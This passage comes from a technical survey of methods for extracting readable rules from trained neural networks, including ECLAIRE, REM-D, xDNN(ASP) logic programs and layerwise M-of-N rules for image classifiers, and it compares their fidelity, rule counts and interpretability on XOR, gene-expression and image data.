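| MB-HIST | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
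| Letters | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

These figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several values for the smallest group of examples that C5.0 may split, then reported the one that did best on the test data. For REM-D and DeepRED\*, they often had to set this minimum very high because the programs otherwise ran for more than six hours. That explains why these two methods produced small but inaccurate rule sets on MiniBooNE.

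ECLAIRE matched or beat the two older decompositional methods on every data set, usually with far fewer rules. On XOR it took about four seconds, compared with almost two minutes for REM-D and six and a half for DeepRED\*. ECLAIRE was still slow on large data sets. It took 49 minutes to extract rules from the MiniBooNE network, while PedC5.0 took less than a minute and a half.

### Why the numbers of rules varied so much

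The results for DeepRED\* and REM-D varied enormously between the five runs. On XOR, REM-D extracted an average of 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE extracted an average of 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had seen similar variation when REM-D extracted 155, 6, 137, 18 and 240 rules from five networks trained on different parts of the MB-HIST data. They suggested that some networks are easier to interpret than others, even when equally accurate.

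Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation in rule counts to the merging. Small changes in the training examples can greatly change a decision tree, and merging magnifies the effect by multiplying the numbers of rules. If the trees give five rules for each of three terms, merging produces 125 rules, but if they give ten, it produces 1,000. ECLAIRE's counts varied much less, which fits this explanation.

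But their comparison doesn't rule out the first explanation. Networks might differ mainly in how complicated the connections between their hidden layers are, and ECLAIRE's results wouldn't reflect that difference because it skips those connections. Its results can be uneven in other ways too. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports later tests on the XOR data in which ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from 99.5% in one run to about 65% in another.

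### XOR and the weakness of C5.0

The hidden layers made by far the biggest difference on XOR. PedC5.0 produced a single rule with no conditions, which always gives the same answer and agrees with the network about half the time. ECLAIRE's rules agreed with the network 91.4% of the time. They also showed which inputs mattered, since they seldom used any of the eight irrelevant ones, while a large share of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED\* did.

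C5.0 fails on XOR, as C4.5 failed on parity, because neither of the two relevant inputs is informative without the other. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the answer is the XOR of two unknown yes-or-no inputs out of n. A tree with four leaves is exact, but a program that judges inputs one by one may build a tree with about 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than chance.

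A hidden layer can split XOR into conditions that are easier to learn. In network B from the earlier XOR comparison, one hidden unit is on when x₁ is true and x₂ is false. A tree can easily learn this condition from the inputs, because testing x₁ alone rules out half the cases. The trained network probably contains similar conditions, which would explain why ECLAIRE succeeds on XOR even though it would fail on the eight-input parity network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer the more general explanation that each hidden layer presents the same examples in a different form, which works like extra training data, and that pooling the rules from several layers reduces overfitting.

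A better black-box method does not need such help. Blanc and colleagues propose a way of choosing tests that also considers small groups of inputs together, and prove that it avoids the failure on XOR. In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) instead replaced C5.0 with column generation, an optimisation technique that searches for a small set of accurate rules without growing a tree. On the XOR data, it found almost exactly the thresholds that define the correct answer, using only the network's inputs and outputs.

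Hemker and colleagues then measured what the hidden layers could add. Their program starts with the black-box rules and uses each hidden layer to predict where those rules disagree with the network. It rewrites the resulting rules in terms of the inputs and keeps them only if they raise fidelity. It kept none on XOR, so PedC5.0's failure was due to its tree-learning program, not a lack of information in the network's outputs.

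### Small gains on real data

ECLAIRE's fidelity was higher than PedC5.0's on four of the five real data sets, but by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points. It also needed more rules, from just over twice as many on the breast cancer data to nearly ten times as many on MiniBooNE. A reader who only wants to predict the network's answers on MiniBooNE might reasonably prefer PedC5.0's 151 rules, with 94.1% fidelity, to ECLAIRE's 1,485, with 94.6%.

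Fidelity understates ECLAIRE's advantage on MB-HIST because 91.3% of the tumours belong to one type, so a rule set can score well by nearly always choosing it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, which measures how well a method separates two classes. Always giving the same answer scores 50%, and perfect separation scores 100%. ECLAIRE scored 77.4%, PedC5.0 72.5% and the network itself 88.4%.

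On Letters, ECLAIRE was less faithful than the black-box baseline. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect the number of classes was the cause. With 26 letters, few examples meet the condition of any one hidden-layer rule, and decision trees do badly when nearly all the examples have the same label. ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 64.7%, with 1,842 rules, when they treated the inputs as an additional layer from which to learn rules. This version combines black-box rules with decompositional ones.

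The choice of tree-learning program mattered far more on this task. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another standard program, the black-box baseline's fidelity rose about 25 points, from 60.3% to 85.2%. ECLAIRE with CART, which also uses the hidden layers, reached 85.3%, 0.1 points above that baseline, or 88.8% with the inputs added, 3.6 points above it.

In another experiment, using only every third hidden layer of the MiniBooNE network roughly halved ECLAIRE's running time and the number of rules, but reduced fidelity only slightly. This suggests that the layers contain largely overlapping information about the network's answers.

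Parity-like problems may be rare in practice. In *Top-down induction of decision trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) acknowledge that one could argue this about real data sets, but they prove that programs such as C4.5 also have limits on other functions. Hemker and colleagues conclude from their experiments that black-box methods are good enough for simple tasks and that examining hidden layers helps on harder ones. The results on real data give little reason to expect large gains in fidelity. The stronger reason to examine hidden layers is to learn how the network reaches its answers, which neither fidelity nor AUC measures.

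### What clinicians could read in the rules

Shams and colleagues developed REM-D for medical research, and they examined the content of its rules more closely than most work on rule extraction does. Their networks had hidden layers of 128 and 16 tanh units. For the two tumour types in MB-HIST, invasive ductal carcinoma and invasive lobular carcinoma, one of the extracted rules reads:

IF CDH1 > 0.4 AND OTUD6B > 0.35 THEN ductal

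CDH1 and OTUD6B are genes, and the numbers are their activity levels on a scale from 0 to 1. Shams and colleagues warn that the exact thresholds may have no biological meaning, but that consistent patterns across many rules can. CDH1 appeared more often than any other gene. Every ductal rule that mentioned it required activity above a threshold, while close to 80% of the lobular rules that mentioned it required activity below a threshold. This matches earlier findings that CDH1 is unusually inactive in lobular tumours.

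The pattern mostly confirms existing knowledge. Shams and colleagues started with 1,000 genes linked to breast cancer and added four others, including CDH1, because researchers already knew that the activity of these four differed between the two types. None of the other three is among the 50 genes that the rules used most. Less expected patterns, such as the rules' frequent use of AURKA, FOXM1 and HYOU1, are more interesting leads for further research. All the ductal rules that used these genes required high activity, and nearly all the lobular ones required low activity.

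Shams and colleagues also used standard tools to look for biological functions shared by the 50 genes most common in the ductal rules. The main themes were the cell cycle and the upkeep of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes.

For a single patient, the rules that apply serve as the explanation. Shams and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented patient whose gene activity was random. Four rules applied, all for ductal carcinoma, and each required CDH1 to be above some level.

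How much we can learn about tumours from these rules depends on how good the network is. On average, the networks classified 88.2% of patients correctly and the rules 88.6%, but always answering "ductal" would have been right for 91.3%. The networks had still learned something about the rarer type, since their average AUC was 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for decision trees trained directly on the data. The networks were much better at predicting oestrogen receptor status, with an accuracy of 95.7%. The rules reached 92.1% and agreed with the networks on 92.6% of patients.

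The rules may also use different genes from the network. Hemker and colleagues point out that a rule set can match a network's answers while using different variables if the inputs are related. This is a serious concern with gene activity, because many genes become more or less active together. CDH1's prominence in the rules is therefore good evidence that its activity helps predict the network's answer, but weaker evidence that the network uses CDH1 itself.

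Shams and colleagues suggest that clinicians could adjust the rules by giving priority to those that mention genes they consider important. They demonstrated this with four randomly picked genes in place of an expert's choices, and rules with three of the four moved up the ranking. Adding rules from a decision tree that used 13 clinical variables, such as age and tumour size, raised the accuracy on oestrogen receptors from 92.1% to 93.3%. Such changes might make the rules more useful to a hospital, but the rules then no longer describe the network alone.

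These findings all concern genes and tumour types, and clinicians could read rules from a black-box method in the same way. The published rules don't show what any of the 128 units in the first hidden layer responded to, or how the 16 units in the second combined those responses.

### An attempt to restore the hierarchy

Shams and colleagues write that REM-D provides a hierarchy of rules across the whole network. The hierarchy exists only briefly, because REM-D replaces the terms for each hidden layer as soon as it has rules from the layer before. ECLAIRE never builds a layer-to-layer hierarchy.

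In *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks' Latent Space*, Wang and Paschke (2023) argue that the rules from decompositional methods are often too large and complex to interpret. Their program, EDICT, uses a hierarchy of decision trees to extract concepts that a network has learned. They report that, on several data sets, EDICT was faster than existing decompositional methods and produced more interpretable rules, with competitive accuracy and fidelity. But matching the network's final answers does not establish that the hierarchy follows the network's layers.

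## xDNN(ASP), which keeps the rules between hidden layers

DeepRED and REM-D both derive rules for how one hidden layer depends on another, then merge them into rules that run straight from inputs to outputs. *xDNN(ASP)*, which Trieu and Son published in January 2026, presents a system that derives similar layer-by-layer rules but keeps them. The system turns a trained network into a logic program, with rules for each step from the inputs through every hidden layer to the output. Trieu and Son want the program to show why the network gave an output, which inputs were involved, and how the hidden layers interacted. Merged rules can help with the first two aims but not the third.

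In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) extracted this type of logic program from an image classifier before Trieu and Son, who believe they are the first to extract one from a deep network. The NeSyFOLD program has terms for only one layer, so it contains no rules between hidden layers.

### Logic programs and answer sets

A logic program is a list of rules, each with a conclusion and possibly some conditions. A rule without conditions is a fact. Conditions can include "not", and "not p" holds if the program cannot prove p. Padalkar and colleagues give the example "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". If the only fact is that Pip is a bird, it follows that Pip flies, because nothing proves that Pip is a penguin. Adding the fact that Pip is a penguin removes that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact can never remove a conclusion.

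An answer set is a set of statements that the program supports as a whole. Trieu, in *Research Summary*, gives the standard test:

1. Guess a set of statements, such as "Pip is a bird" and "Pip flies".
2. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts. The guess doesn't include "Pip is a penguin", so the rule about flying stays.
3. Erase the remaining "not" conditions. The rule becomes "Pip flies if Pip is a bird".
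4. Derive everything that follows from the facts and the remaining rules. If the result is exactly the guess, as it is here, the guess is an answer set.

The programs that xDNN(ASP) extracts have exactly one answer set for each input to the network, and ideally it contains the network's answer. There is only one because a rule about one layer refers only to the layer before, so the rules can't be circular. Circular rules can have several answer sets. For example, "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two, one containing only p and the other only q.

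### Building the program

xDNN(ASP) learns decision trees layer by layer, starting at the output, as DeepRED does. It uses C5.0 and skips the merging. For each intermediate term, it keeps only the paths of the tree that lead to "true". If none of the resulting rules applies, the program treats the term as false. It can also write "not" in front of an existing term instead of defining the opposite term separately.

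This use of "not" reduces the number of rules needed. But if C5.0 misses one way of making a term true, the program treats the term as false rather than marking it as unknown, and carries that result into the next layer.

Each rule for a class has a confidence value. Among the training examples that meet the rule's conditions, this is the share that belong to that class. To classify an input, Trieu and Son count the applicable rules for each class and use the confidence values to break ties. These values come from the network's recorded activations, so they don't reflect errors in the rules for earlier layers, and a conclusion can have 100% confidence even if it rests on a faulty intermediate rule.

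Trieu and Son state that the program's size grows in proportion to the network's. This is plausible because a fixed set of training examples limits the number of useful thresholds per unit, and the program defines each term only once, however many later rules use it. Doubling the number of units therefore only doubles the upper limit on the number of rules. Trieu and Son warn that the whole program may still be hard to inspect by eye, and they give no rule counts for their experiments.

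DeepRED learns its output rules from the network's own predictions, but the published algorithm for xDNN(ASP) learns them from the correct labels in the training data. Where the network misclassifies a training example, xDNN(ASP) is therefore learning rules that correct the network's prediction instead of describing it.

### A network for XOR

Trieu and Son illustrate the method on a network with two yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of four and two tanh units. They trained it on the four cases of XOR, each repeated twice. The table shows the activations, rounded to three decimals, with units numbered from zero as in their paper.

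| x₁ | x₂ | Layer 1, unit 0 | Layer 1, unit 1 | Layer 1, unit 2 | Layer 1, unit 3 | Layer 2, unit 0 | Layer 2, unit 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.333 | 0.223 | −0.359 | −0.307 | −0.441 | 0.606 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.932 | 0.746 | 0.439 | −0.888 | −0.231 | −0.626 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.419 | 0.702 | −0.839 | 0.457 | 0.521 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.705 | 0.923 | −0.354 | −0.540 | −0.372 | 0.690 | 0 |

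C5.0 first looks for a test on layer 2 that separates the classes. Unit 0 is enough, because its activation is −0.372 or lower for both cases of class 0 and higher for both cases of class 1. The next tree explains "unit 0 of layer 2 ≤ −0.372" with two thresholds on unit 1 of layer 1, and two further trees explain those in terms of the inputs. The complete program has six rules:

- IF layer 2, unit 0 ≤ −0.372 THEN class 0
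- IF not (layer 2, unit 0 ≤ −0.372) THEN class 1
- IF layer 1, unit 1 ≤ 0.223 THEN layer 2, unit 0 ≤ −0.372
- IF layer 1, unit 1 > 0.746 THEN layer 2, unit 0 ≤ −0.372
- IF x₁ ≤ 0 AND x₂ ≤ 0 THEN layer 1, unit 1 ≤ 0.223
- IF x₁ > 0 AND x₂ > 0 THEN layer 1, unit 1 > 0.746

The third and fourth rules are the hidden-to-hidden rules that ECLAIRE never learns. When both inputs are on, the last rule gives "unit 1 > 0.746", the fourth gives "layer 2, unit 0 ≤ −0.372", and the first gives class 0. When only x₁ is on, neither of the last two rules applies, so neither term about layer 1 can be proved. The term about layer 2 then can't be proved either, and the second rule gives class 1.

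Merging these rules would give "class 0 if both inputs are off or both are on, and class 1 otherwise", which is the truth table for XOR. In the unmerged program, each intermediate term also has a meaning. "Unit 1 ≤ 0.223" means that both inputs are off, and "unit 1 > 0.746" means that both are on. One unit therefore distinguishes three situations, with a low activation for no active inputs, a middling one for one and a high one for two. The four activations show that the unit computes approximately tanh(0.64x₁ + 0.74x₂ + 0.23). Because the two weights are similar, the unit roughly counts the active inputs, which would be hidden if it were treated as simply on or off.

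The rules are reliable only for the four cases in the table. If both inputs were 0.1, the last rule would predict an activation above 0.746 for unit 1, but the formula gives about 0.35.

### Asking the program for reasons

A logic program's conclusions on individual inputs can also be explained. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) presents xASP2, a tool that draws a graph of the reasoning steps that show why a statement is true or false in an answer set. The graph contains no circular reasoning and uses as few assumptions as possible.

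For the XOR network with both inputs on, such a graph would lead from the two inputs through one term in each hidden layer to class 0. Explaining class 1 requires a tool that can show why a statement is false, because the program reaches that class only by failing to prove something. According to Trieu, some similar tools cannot explain false statements. With x₁ on and x₂ off, the explanation would be that the rule for "both off" fails because x₁ is on, and the rule for "both on" fails because x₂ is off.

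Trieu and Son suggest using the extracted programs in this way but don't demonstrate it. Such a graph would faithfully explain the program's answer. It would also explain the network's answer if the intermediate rules matched the network's computation, but in the XOR example they don't fully match it.

### Several explanations for one network

The program's rule for layer 2 mentions only unit 1 of layer 1, but at least one other unit in layer 1 must also contribute to the activation of unit 0 in layer 2. If no other unit contributed, that activation would either always rise or always fall as unit 1 rose, because tanh is an increasing function. In the table, it instead rises from −0.441 to 0.521 and then falls to −0.231 and −0.372 as unit 1 rises from 0.223 to 0.702, 0.746 and 0.923.

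C5.0 could also have picked any of the other three units. For unit 0 of layer 1, both cases of class 0 lie between −0.705 and −0.333, and both cases of class 1 lie outside that range. Units 2 and 3 also separate the classes with two thresholds.

The network did not have to learn this. With two yes-or-no inputs, a first-layer unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b has four possible sums: b, b + w₁, b + w₂ and b + w₁ + w₂. If the weights have the same sign, the lowest and highest sums belong to "both off" and "both on". If the signs differ, they belong to the two cases with exactly one input on. Either way, two thresholds separate the classes, so almost any random weights would work. The first-layer part of the program therefore gives little information about what training achieved.

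The choice of unit changes the explanation. The thresholds on unit 1 correspond to OR and AND, the hidden units of network A in the earlier comparison of two XOR networks. The thresholds on unit 0 would correspond to "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", the hidden units of network B. Both descriptions perfectly fit the activations recorded from this network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this ambiguity is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and tried every way of removing units and connections. They found 85 smaller networks inside it that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these networks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each unit's reading had to fit both its activations and the readings of the units feeding into it. The smaller networks had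 an average of 535.8 consistent readings each.

Experiments that changed the activations did not show which algorithm the network used to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues took two possible algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent their intermediate steps. They required that replacing a group's activations with those from another input change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

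The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased both hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. They acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control the network. But someone who reads an xDNN(ASP) program to learn how a network computes its answer needs a reason beyond a perfect fit to the records to prefer that program to the alternatives.

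### Experiments with two and three relevant inputs

Trieu and Son tested xDNN(ASP) on two artificial tasks. One is the XOR task from the ECLAIRE experiments, in which two of ten numerical inputs determine the answer. The other, Modified-XOR, is the parity of three of the ten inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. They tried various network sizes and training settings and reported some of the networks that exceeded 90% accuracy.

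The table gives the accuracy of each network and its program. Trieu and Son call the ratio of these accuracies fidelity. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares of inputs on which the network and program could agree, calculated from their accuracies.

| Relevant inputs | Hidden units | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, program | Ratio | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 97.6% | 90.3–97.7% |
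| 2 | 128 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 89.2–98.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 96.2% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 90.0–97.6% |
| 2 | 128 | 95.5% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 88.7–97.7% |
| 2 | 32 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 97.4% | 87.7–97.5% |
| 3 | 128 | 91.9% | 83.4% | 90.8% | 75.3–91.5% |
| 3 | 16 | 90.8% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 73.4–91.8% |
| 3 | 64 | 92.3% | 82.4% | 89.3% | 74.7–90.1% |
| 3 | 32 | 90.3% | 80.7% | 89.4% | 71.0–90.4% |
| 3 | 10 | 92.1% | 82.8% | 89.9% | 74.9–90.7% |

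The ratio is always near the highest possible agreement, which the program reaches only if it is wrong wherever the network is wrong. The ratio can therefore overstate the actual agreement, as it does for ECLAIRE on the two-input task. ECLAIRE's rules were 91.8% accurate and the network 96.6%, which gives a ratio of 95.0%, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the answers input by input and found agreement of only 91.4%. Trieu and Son don't report input-by-input agreement for xDNN(ASP), where it would be especially useful because their programs learn from the correct answers.

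With two relevant inputs, the programs were 1.2 to 2.5 points less accurate than the networks, and with three they were 8.2 to 9.9 points less accurate. A likely cause is that the trees in the bottom layer of rules test one number at a time but have to approximate weighted sums of ten numbers.

Even so, the programs did much better than ordinary decision trees. A tree that Trieu and Son trained directly on the data with the Weka software package was 84.4% accurate with two relevant inputs and 52.3% with three, which is barely better than guessing. The hidden activations evidently made the three-input task much easier for C5.0. The size of the advantage depends on which software builds the ordinary tree, though. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported 52.6% for C5.0 on the two-input task. They had turned on an option that drops seemingly unhelpful inputs before growing the tree, which may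 partly explain why it did so much worse than Weka's.

Trieu and Son also ranked the inputs by how often they appeared in each program's rules. In the two-input task, the two relevant inputs ranked highest. SHAP, a black-box method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's answers, also ranked these two highest, so this finding did not require the intermediate rules.

None of these results tests the rules between hidden layers. Trieu and Son state that the networks in the first experiment had one hidden layer, so there were no such rules to extract. They don't state the number of layers for the second experiment, but they list only one number of hidden units for each network, and their calculation for a 128-unit network adds up scores for exactly 128 units. Those networks probably had one hidden layer too. If so, the six-unit XOR network provides their only example of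 a hidden-to-hidden rule.

### Impact scores

Trieu and Son could score each hidden unit's impact because hidden units appear on both sides of the rules. The impact is the number of times a unit appears in the conclusions of rules multiplied by the number of times it appears in conditions. A unit scores highly if the program has many rules for determining its state and also uses that state often.

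In the program for the small XOR network, unit 1 of layer 1 appears in two conclusions and two conditions, so its impact is 2 × 2 = 4. Unit 0 of layer 2 also scores 4. The other four units appear in no rules and score zero. The zero score is wrong for at least one of the other three units in layer 1, because unit 1 alone cannot produce the activations recorded in layer 2. Impact measures a unit's role in the extracted program, which can differ greatly from its role in the network.

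In the three-input task, a few of the 128 hidden units accounted for most of the total impact. Trieu and Son took this as a sign that the network was larger than necessary and trained a new one with ten hidden units. The new network was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original. The program extracted from it was slightly less accurate than the original program, at 82.8% compared with 83.4%.

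This shows that ten units are enough for the task, but not that the high-scoring units accounted for most of the original network's performance, because the new network learned its weights from scratch. Trieu and Son's other results also suggested that a small network would be enough, since one with 16 units had reached 90.8%.

Researchers could test this directly on the original network by switching off its ten highest-scoring units and measuring how far accuracy falls, then doing the same with ten units chosen at random. They could also keep only the high-scoring units, with their weights unchanged, and see how much accuracy remains. If several units carry the same information, as in the XOR example, switching off the one named in the rules might make little difference to accuracy.

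Trieu and Son propose scoring groups of hidden units in future work, mainly to reduce computation. Scoring groups might also work better for networks like their XOR example, because at least two units in that network's first layer jointly determine the state of the next layer.

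## Rules for each layer of convolutional image classifiers

The network that Trieu and Son used to illustrate xDNN(ASP) has only six hidden units, so it can't show whether short rules can describe the connections inside a larger network. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) tests this on each layer of several image classifiers by varying how long the rules can be and recording how often the rules are wrong. *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019) describes the same experiments at greater length.

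Image classifiers commonly begin with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and compute a weighted sum at every position. Each filter therefore has a map of units, one per position, which all share the same weights.

### Finding a rule for one unit

The method describes each unit with an M-of-N rule, the form Towell and Shavlik extracted from their DNA networks. It turns activations into yes-or-no terms using information gain, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the ten digits are equally common, a threshold that perfectly separated 0–4 from 5–9 would have an information gain of one bit, the maximum for any yes-or-no term.

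1. Choose a threshold for the unit. The program picks the value with the highest information gain about the network's answer, which gives a term such as "unit 5 > 0.3".
2. Choose a threshold for each of the unit's inputs. The program picks the value with the highest information gain about whether the unit is above its own threshold.
3. Put NOT in front of the term for any input with a negative weight.
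4. Sort the terms by the size of their weights, ignoring the signs.
5. Test every rule of the form "at least M of the first N terms are true", along with "always true" and "always false", and keep the rule with the best score.

Sorting the inputs by weight reduces the search for a unit with 25 inputs from about 419 million possible M-of-N rules to the 325 that take their terms from the top of the list. Odense proves that these include the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are yes-or-no values and every combination is equally common. In images, some combinations are more common than others, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If two inputs with large weights nearly always agree, including both improves a rule only slightly, and an input with a smaller weight might be more useful than the second.

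In a convolutional layer, the program tests only one unit per filter, at the position with the highest information gain about the network's answer. Even the highest gain can be tiny. It was 0.05 bits for one filter in a network that classifies pictures of clothing.

### Weighing errors against length

The score to minimise is L = E + βC, where E is the rule's error, C is its complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree:

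E = (1/|I|) × Σ |R(x) − H(x)|

Here I is the set of test inputs. R(x) is 1 if the rule predicts that the unit is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and H(x) is 1 if the unit is above its threshold and 0 otherwise.

Complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would contain if someone wrote it out as ordinary IF-THEN rules. A "2 of 3" rule becomes three rules with two conditions each, or six conditions. In general the number is M × (N choose M), where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M things from N. The formula takes the logarithm and divides it by the logarithm for the longest possible rule:

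C = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(K × (n choose K))

In this formula, n is the number of inputs to the unit, and K is (n + 1)/2, rounded up. For a "3 of 6" rule and a unit with 25 inputs, the numerator is log(3 × 20) = log 60. The denominator is log(13 × 5,200,300), or about log 67.6 million, so C is 0.227.

Odense gives four rules for the clothing network's filter, which takes patches of 5 × 5 pixels as input. The table also lists the rules' scores for three values of β.

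| Rule | E | C | L, β = 0.5 | L, β = 1 | L, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.061 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.288 | 0.742 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.077 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.215 | 0.491 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.199 | 0.397 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.330 | 0 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

With no penalty, "3 of 6" is the best choice because it has the lowest error. The best choice becomes "2 of 4" at β = 0.5, "2 of 3" at β = 1 and a single pixel at β = 3. The rules stay mostly accurate until the last step, when the error more than triples.

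Complexity scores are hard to compare between layers because the scale depends on the number of inputs. A "3 of 6" rule scores 0.64 for a unit with nine inputs, 0.23 for one with 25 and 0.05 for one with 128. Comparing the same layer in two networks of the same design avoids this problem.

### Testing each layer separately

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested every rule on the network's own activations. For a third-layer rule, they ran an image through the network, took the second layer's activations, and checked whether the rule predicted the actual state of the third-layer unit. If they had used the states predicted by the second layer's rules, errors in the rules for any earlier layer could also have caused a poor result.

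This isolates each layer but doesn't show how well the rules would work as a chain. Suppose a final rule requires at least three of five terms, and the earlier rules get each term right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When all five terms are true, the final rule gives the right answer 99% of the time, because at least three terms have to be wrong to change it. When exactly three are true, it is right only 78% of the time. A rule that is perfect on the network's own activations can therefore lose little or much of its accuracy when it is applied to the outputs of earlier rules, depending on how close the number of true terms is to the threshold.

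The extracted rules don't form a chain, because the program chooses thresholds separately for each unit it explains. A rule for one layer might conclude "unit 7 > 0.5", while a rule for the next layer has the condition "unit 7 > 0.7". Odense describes ways to choose one threshold per unit but did not try them, reasoning that a chain would be no more accurate than the rules for its worst layer. The example of the five terms shows that a chain can be more accurate than that.

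### Three networks for handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks, each with two convolutional layers of 16 and 8 filters, a third layer of 128 linear units, and a final layer with one unit per digit. One used ReLU units in its convolutional layers, and another used tanh units. Both learned all their layers together from labelled images.

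The remaining network used ReLU units, but its first three layers were trained without labels as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input from its hidden activations. Its final layer was then trained to classify the digits.

In the ReLU and tanh networks, the third layer was much harder to describe with rules than the first two, and even its best rules made more errors. The complexity scale doesn't explain this, since it favours units with many inputs, and each third-layer unit takes input from all eight maps in the previous layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of these inputs have too little effect individually to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. Towell and Shavlik had traced many of MofN's errors to the same cause.

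The rules' lowest error in each layer was nearly the same whether the network used ReLU or tanh. But in the first three layers, the rules for the tanh network could be made much simpler than those for the ReLU network before their error rose significantly. This was true even of the third layer, which is linear in both networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that tanh units have fewer inputs that matter only slightly, because the function flattens out at both ends.

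Training the network as an autoencoder made its hidden layers easier to describe overall. In the second layer, the autoencoder's rules had lower errors than the ReLU network's at every level of complexity. They were also better than the tanh network's rules at medium complexity, with 6.1% error at a complexity of 0.144 against 6.6% at 0.18, but the simpler rules were worse, with 9.6% error at 0.053 against 8.4% at 0.048. The autoencoder's third layer was easier to describe than that of either other network.

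The exception was its final layer, for which the program found no accurate rules at any complexity. In the other two networks, only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate. These differences come from one network of each kind, so some may be due to chance in training.

### Rules for the final layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then examined the final layers of two more networks, both trained end to end. One recognised 40 people in the Olivetti face photographs, and the other classified the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The last column of the table gives an example rule, worked out from the formula, that has the complexity reported for β = 0.1.

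| Data set | Inputs per unit | Complexity, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% | 2 of 9 |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% | 30 of 60 |

On MNIST, a small penalty made the rules much simpler and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A complexity of 0.7 corresponds to roughly a "45 of 90" rule, which is too complicated to use as an explanation, while a "4 of 8" rule is easy to read. The Fashion-MNIST rules have the same complexity score as the MNIST ones but are much longer, because each final unit has eight times as many inputs. With an average complexity of 0.06, some of them must list dozens of hidden units.

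The accuracies look higher than they should because each rule predicts only whether the unit for one class is on. The unit for the digit 7 is off for about 90% of the images, so a rule that always predicts "off" is about 90% accurate. The MNIST rules make 87% fewer errors than this trivial rule. With 40 equally common faces, always predicting "off" would be 97.5% accurate.

Small errors in separate rules can also add up. If each of the ten MNIST rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, and no two are wrong on the same image, then 13% of images have an error from one of the rules.

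The rules match the network much less closely on images designed to fool it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digits slightly so that the MNIST network misclassified every one. When they replaced its final layer with M-of-N rules, the rules classified 376 correctly, so they disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images. The researchers present this as a possible defence against such attacks. The attacks may work by changing many hidden activations that have small effects and that the rules leave out.

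### One face and five hidden units

One of the Olivetti rules shows what a final-layer rule can add to a black-box explanation. The network recognises person 32 exactly when at least three of these five terms are true:

- unit 71 is on
- unit 154 is on
- unit 228 is off
- unit 238 is off
- unit 246 is off

"On" means above the unit's threshold. The rule agreed with the network on every photograph, although the final layer has 256 inputs.

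Odense used LIME to find out what the five units respond to. LIME is a black-box method that blanks out patches of a photograph and estimates how much each patch affects an output. It highlighted the area above the right eye, among others, when applied to the network's answer for one photograph. It did not highlight that area when Odense applied it separately to the terms for units 71, 228 and 246. Odense suggests that LIME's settings may have caused the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that the area affects the answer through unit 154, which is also in the rule. A different visualisation method found that the area matters to that unit.

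LIME can highlight a region that affects the answer, but only the rule shows how the hidden units combine. For example, if all five terms are true, changing a region that affects just one of them won't change the answer. The images meant to show what each unit responds to were too indistinct to interpret precisely. The shoulders mattered to all five units, which may mean that the network partly recognises people by their clothes.

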